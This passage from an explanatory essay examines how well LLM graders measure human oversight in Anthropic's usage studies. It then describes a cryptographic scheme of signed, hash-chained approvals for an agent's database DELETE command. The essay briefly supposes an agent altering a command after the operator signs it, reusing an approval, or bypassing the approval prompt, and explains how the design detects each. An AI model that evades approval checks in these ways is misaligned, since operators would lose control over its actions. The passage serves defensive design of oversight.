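Shao and colleagues tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each question, they graded ten conversations by hand and compared their answers with a Claude model's. The answers matched only 56 percent of the time at first, so they rewrote the questions until the model agreed with them on every sampled conversation. But a grader that is wrong one time in ten would get all ten right about a third of the time. The researchers also measured this agreement on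 the same conversations they had used to revise the questions.

With about 245,000 graded conversations in the main study, chance alone would move the 72 percent figure by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. But if Claude consistently mislabels one level as another, grading more conversations would not correct the error.

Questions that force an answer are a common source of error. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running, and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Shao's question avoided this by allowing "not applicable", but other wording problems are hard to spot. Anthropic removed one question from the results of another research group, at Oxford, because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic (2026) also reports that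 some questions that worked on WildChat, where conversations are more casual, failed on real Claude conversations.

A grader can also err mainly in one direction. In its February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and Claude labeled 73 percent of them as involving a human in some way. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand, the "no human" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was involved. Suppose people were involved in 600 of every 1,000 tool calls, and Claude labeled all of those correctly but also mislabeled a third of the other 400. It would then report human involvement in about 733 calls, or 73 percent, when the true figure was 60 percent.

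Anthropic therefore calls its figure an upper bound. But it notes that customers may review an agent's work in their own systems, where the review isn't visible to Claude, so the count may leave out some human control.

A third study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. The model attributed to users about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. This suggests that users had substantial control over the goals but little say over the code itself.

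It can be hard to tell whether the user or the agent made a decision. When Claude Code stops by itself, the most common reason (35 percent of these stops) is to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks the first option has made a decision, but Claude wrote the options. Anthropic checked some of the model's other grades against automatic records. More than 90 percent of the sessions it labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes, but no automatic record shows whose idea a change was.

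Outsiders depend on the company for all of this. Shao's team at Stanford was one of three groups in a pilot programme. Anthropic ran and paid for the analysis, and reviewed the results before sharing them. Under the agreements, it could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but could not otherwise control the findings. Anthropic has published the totals, so anyone can reanalyse them, but nobody outside the company can regrade the conversations. The sample for Shao's team also left out business customers and Anthropic's agent products, so its 72 percent figure is weak evidence about agents such as the retailer's.

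### Signing an approval

Usage statistics describe thousands of people at once, but a court or an insurer may need to know whether one person approved one action. The retailer's ordinary log shows this, but anyone with access to the file could have changed it after the customers disappeared. The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs does not by itself prevent such tampering.

Cryptography makes such changes detectable. Suppose the operator has a security key, a small device that stores a secret number and signs data when its owner touches it. When the agent proposes the DELETE command, the approval could work like this:

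1. The harness writes a record with the exact command, the database, the time, the operator's account and a number it will never use again.
2. Software computes the record's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the record changes.
3. The operator touches the key, which signs the hash. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public number, but only the key can produce it.
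4. A program in front of the database compares the signed record with the command it has received, and runs the command only if they match and nobody has used the approval before.
5. The log stores the signed record together with the hash of the previous entry.

If the agent changes the command after the operator signs it, the hashes no longer match and the database never receives the changed command. The unique number prevents the agent from using one approval twice.

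The last step protects the order of the log. If H is the function that computes a hash, the entry for the operator's sixty-first approval contains

`hash 61 = H(record 61, hash 60)`

Changing or removing an earlier record would change every later hash. A dishonest administrator could still cut off the end of the log or recalculate the chain without an inconvenient entry. To guard against this, the retailer could send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. The outside party would learn nothing about the customers but could later prove what the log looked like at that time. The hourly hashes would also limit how far the recorded times could be off, since the harness's clock might be wrong.

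Companies already use parts of this design. Amazon's CloudTrail service records activity in a customer's cloud account. Every hour, it can issue a signed file containing the hashes of the latest logs and a link to the previous signed file. The logs record which account made a request, but not whether a person approved it.

European payment rules link an approval to an exact action. Since September 2019, banks have had to show customers the amount and recipient of any online payment they are approving, and create a code that becomes invalid if either changes.

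Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, applies the idea to AI agents that shop. A shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate" for particular goods at a particular price, which records step approval. A shopper who will be away signs an "intent mandate", which sets limits on the agent's purchases and records goal-setting control.

Signing the text of a command may not determine what the command does. The retailer's DELETE command contains no customer numbers, so the records it removes depend on what is in the database when it runs. If 200 more people sign up in a shop between approval and execution, the same signed command deletes their records too. The harness could fix this by putting the exact list of records into the signed document and deleting only those.

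An auditor also needs to know that the log is complete. A chain of hashes can show that nobody removed an entry, but not that every deletion was logged. The auditor could compare the approvals with the database's own record of deletions. Any deletion without a matching approval would mean that the agent or an employee had bypassed the prompt. The auditor needs the retailer's cooperation for this, but not that of the company that made the agent.

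Even a complete log proves only that someone used the operator's key. A key that requires a fingerprint makes it more likely that the operator used it, but faulty or malicious software could display one command and send another for signing. The log should therefore include exactly what the screen showed.

None of this shows that the operator read or understood the command. If the operator signs the faulty DELETE, every check still succeeds, and the retailer has strong evidence only of who approved deleting 3,999 customer records. An approval within half a second was careless, but a slower one may have been too, so the retailer still needs seeded tests.
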